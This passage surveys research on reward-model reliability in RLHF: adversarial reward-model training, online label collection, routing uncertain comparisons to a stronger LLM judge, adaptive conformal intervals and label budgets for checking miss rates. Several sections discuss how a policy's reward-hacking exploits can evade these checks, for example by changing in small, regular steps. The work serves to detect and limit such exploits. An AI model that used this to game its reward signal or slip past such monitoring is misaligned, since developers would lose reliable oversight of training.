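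In reinforcement learning on real preference data, language-model judges rated policies as improving for two to three times as many steps with an adversarially trained reward model as with an ordinary one. In a separate experiment with a gold reward, adversarial training raised the peak reward only slightly, so its main benefit was delaying the decline in reward. The whole procedure took three times as much computation as ordinary training.

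Bukharin and colleagues also measured how well disagreement indicates poor quality. Its correlation with gold reward was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on the attacker's. This supports using disagreement to find extreme failures, and it may explain why penalizing disagreement on every response sometimes hurts.

No person labels the new pairs, so if a fifth of the attacks fail, as they did on the 340-billion-parameter model, a fifth of the new labels may be wrong or arbitrary. The researchers acknowledge that the attacker can miss responses that all the reward models overrate.

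### New labels from the current policy

People can recognize a bad response even if every reward model gives it a high score. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) argues that the coverage of a fixed dataset limits how efficiently a policy can learn, so developers need to collect data actively as the policy changes.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested this at Google DeepMind with a 9-billion-parameter policy. Their algorithm updates both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. An ensemble of output heads estimates the uncertainty of the rewards, and the algorithm uses this estimate to choose which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the policy matched one that had learned from 200,000 comparisons of the original policy's responses. Asghari and colleagues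 extrapolate to a thousandfold saving at a million labels, far beyond the 200,000 training prompts they used.

The tenfold saving came from several changes made together, so it doesn't show how much the uncertainty estimates contributed. When Gleave and Irving used uncertainty to choose labels from a fixed pool, it had no significant advantage over random choice. The comparisons behind the tenfold saving also came from a simulator, a larger reward model trained on human feedback, so the preferences didn't change over time.

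Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online algorithms eventually collapsed even though they updated the reward model as new labels arrived. In their own online algorithm, the training signal for a response is its predicted chance of beating another response, minus one half. Adding a small positive constant to this signal prevented the collapse without lowering the learning rate.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

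A developer can save expensive judgments for the comparisons where the reward model is least certain. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model that reads two responses together and predicts the difference in their rewards, which avoids the arbitrary offset in scores given to responses individually. A Gaussian process layer on top gives an uncertainty estimate that grows with distance from the training data. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 judges the pair instead.

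On RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether style misleads a reward model, the reward model was right on 68.0% of pairs and DeepSeek-R1 on 88.1%. The table compares sending the most uncertain pairs to the judge with sending the same number at random:

| Share of pairs sent | Accuracy, most uncertain | Accuracy, random |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
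| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

With 44% of the judge calls, uncertainty-based routing achieved 69% of the improvement the judge could add, compared with 45% for random routing. The uncertainty estimates are clearly informative, but many errors remain among the pairs with low uncertainty.

The benefit was smaller when Xu and colleagues used the combined system to train policies. Sending about 18% of pairs to the judge gave a win rate of 29.8% on Arena-Hard, compared with 28.5% for random routing and 28.1% without the judge. The researchers used the judgments only for the current policy update and didn't add them to the reward model's training data, so it would make the same mistakes next time. As future work, they suggest sending the most uncertain cases to people.

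High uncertainty about which response is better also doesn't mean that consulting a better judge would help much. If two responses are almost equally good, the reward model may be very uncertain, but a better judge would hardly improve the outcome. Landesberg compared ways of choosing which prompts get reference scores in best-of-N, with a budget that covered a quarter of the prompts. Choosing by the gap between the judge's scores achieved only 5% of the optimal gain. Asking the judge for 95% intervals and choosing the prompts with the widest ones achieved 26%, and scoring the same response repeatedly did about as well.

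### Adjusting the intervals as labels arrive

New labels can also correct the width of conformal intervals without a model of how the policy changed. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, aim for a miss rate $\alpha$ but build each interval for an adjustable rate $\alpha_t$. After the true label arrives, the developer sets $\mathrm{err}_t$ to 1 if the interval missed it and to 0 otherwise, then applies

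$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

With a target of $\alpha = 0.1$ and the paper's step size of $\gamma = 0.005$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval. A hit raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.0005.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Their total is $\alpha_{T+1} - \alpha_1$, and $\alpha_t$ can't go more than one step outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0 the interval is infinite and can't miss, and above 1 it is empty and can't hit. Therefore

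$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1\} + \gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

If $\alpha_1$ is also 0.1, the right-hand side is $181/T$. Guaranteeing an average miss rate within 5 percentage points of the target therefore takes 3,620 labels, and guaranteeing one within 1 percentage point takes 18,100. The guarantee does not depend on how the responses arise, so it still holds if an optimizer changes the policy and the developer retrains the reward model at every step.

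But this guarantee covers only the average miss rate over the stream. Infinite intervals for nine of every ten responses and an empty interval for the tenth would satisfy it. If 5% of responses are exploits, every one of their intervals can miss while the overall miss rate stays at 10%. And if every interval suddenly starts to miss, $\alpha_t$ falls from 0.1 to below zero only after 23 misses. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it applies only to the average.

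The update also needs the true label after each step, and another reward model's score can't replace it. In their experiments, Gibbs and Candès computed intervals for stock-market volatility, which anyone can observe the next day, so no one had to label the data. Their method kept coverage near 90% even for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when fixed intervals failed.

*Conformal Prediction-Enabled Sequence-Level Policy Optimization for Reasoning Language Models* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that keeps a calibration buffer during language-model training. The buffer stores how much recent updates changed the probability of each response, rather than true labels or reward-model scores. Each change is recorded as a likelihood ratio averaged geometrically over the tokens. The algorithm then clips ratios outside a band that held about 90% of the recent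 ones.

The band limits unusually large updates but carries no information about reward errors. A policy that learns an exploit in small, regular steps would stay inside it. The rewards came from exact checkers. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 34.1%, compared with 33.4% under fixed clipping. The paper states that its results do not establish a KL constraint or an improvement in reward.

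### The cost of checking each round

A developer who only wants to know whether 90% intervals still work can label a random sample of the current policy's responses. To estimate a miss rate of about 10% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the sample needs

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{0.05^2} \approx 138$$

labels, or about 140. Estimating it to within 2 points takes about 860. If the developer checks 20 rounds and wants all 20 estimates to be within 5 points with 95% confidence, a simple correction for repeated testing raises the cost to about 330 labels per round.

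The 140 labels used to measure the miss rate have to be separate from the labels collected for the most uncertain responses, which would probably make the rate look too high. If the product uses best-of-N, the developer has to label the responses that best-of-N selects, since random draws from the policy would make the miss rate look too low. The developer could also use the same 140 labels to recalibrate the intervals, which restores ordinary coverage for the current policy until its next update, but checking the new intervals then takes another labeled sample.

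Checking each update takes relatively few extra labels if a developer updates the policy in a few large rounds. In a system like the one at Google DeepMind, which updates after every 64 comparisons, checking each update would take more than twice as many labels as training. Checking after every 20 updates would add about 11% to the number of labels, but the policy could change a lot between checks.

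A sample of 140 is also too small to find rare exploits reliably. If 1% of responses are exploits, a sample of this size will contain none 24% of the time. Even if the intervals miss on every exploit, the overall miss rate rises by at most one percentage point, which is well within the margin of error.
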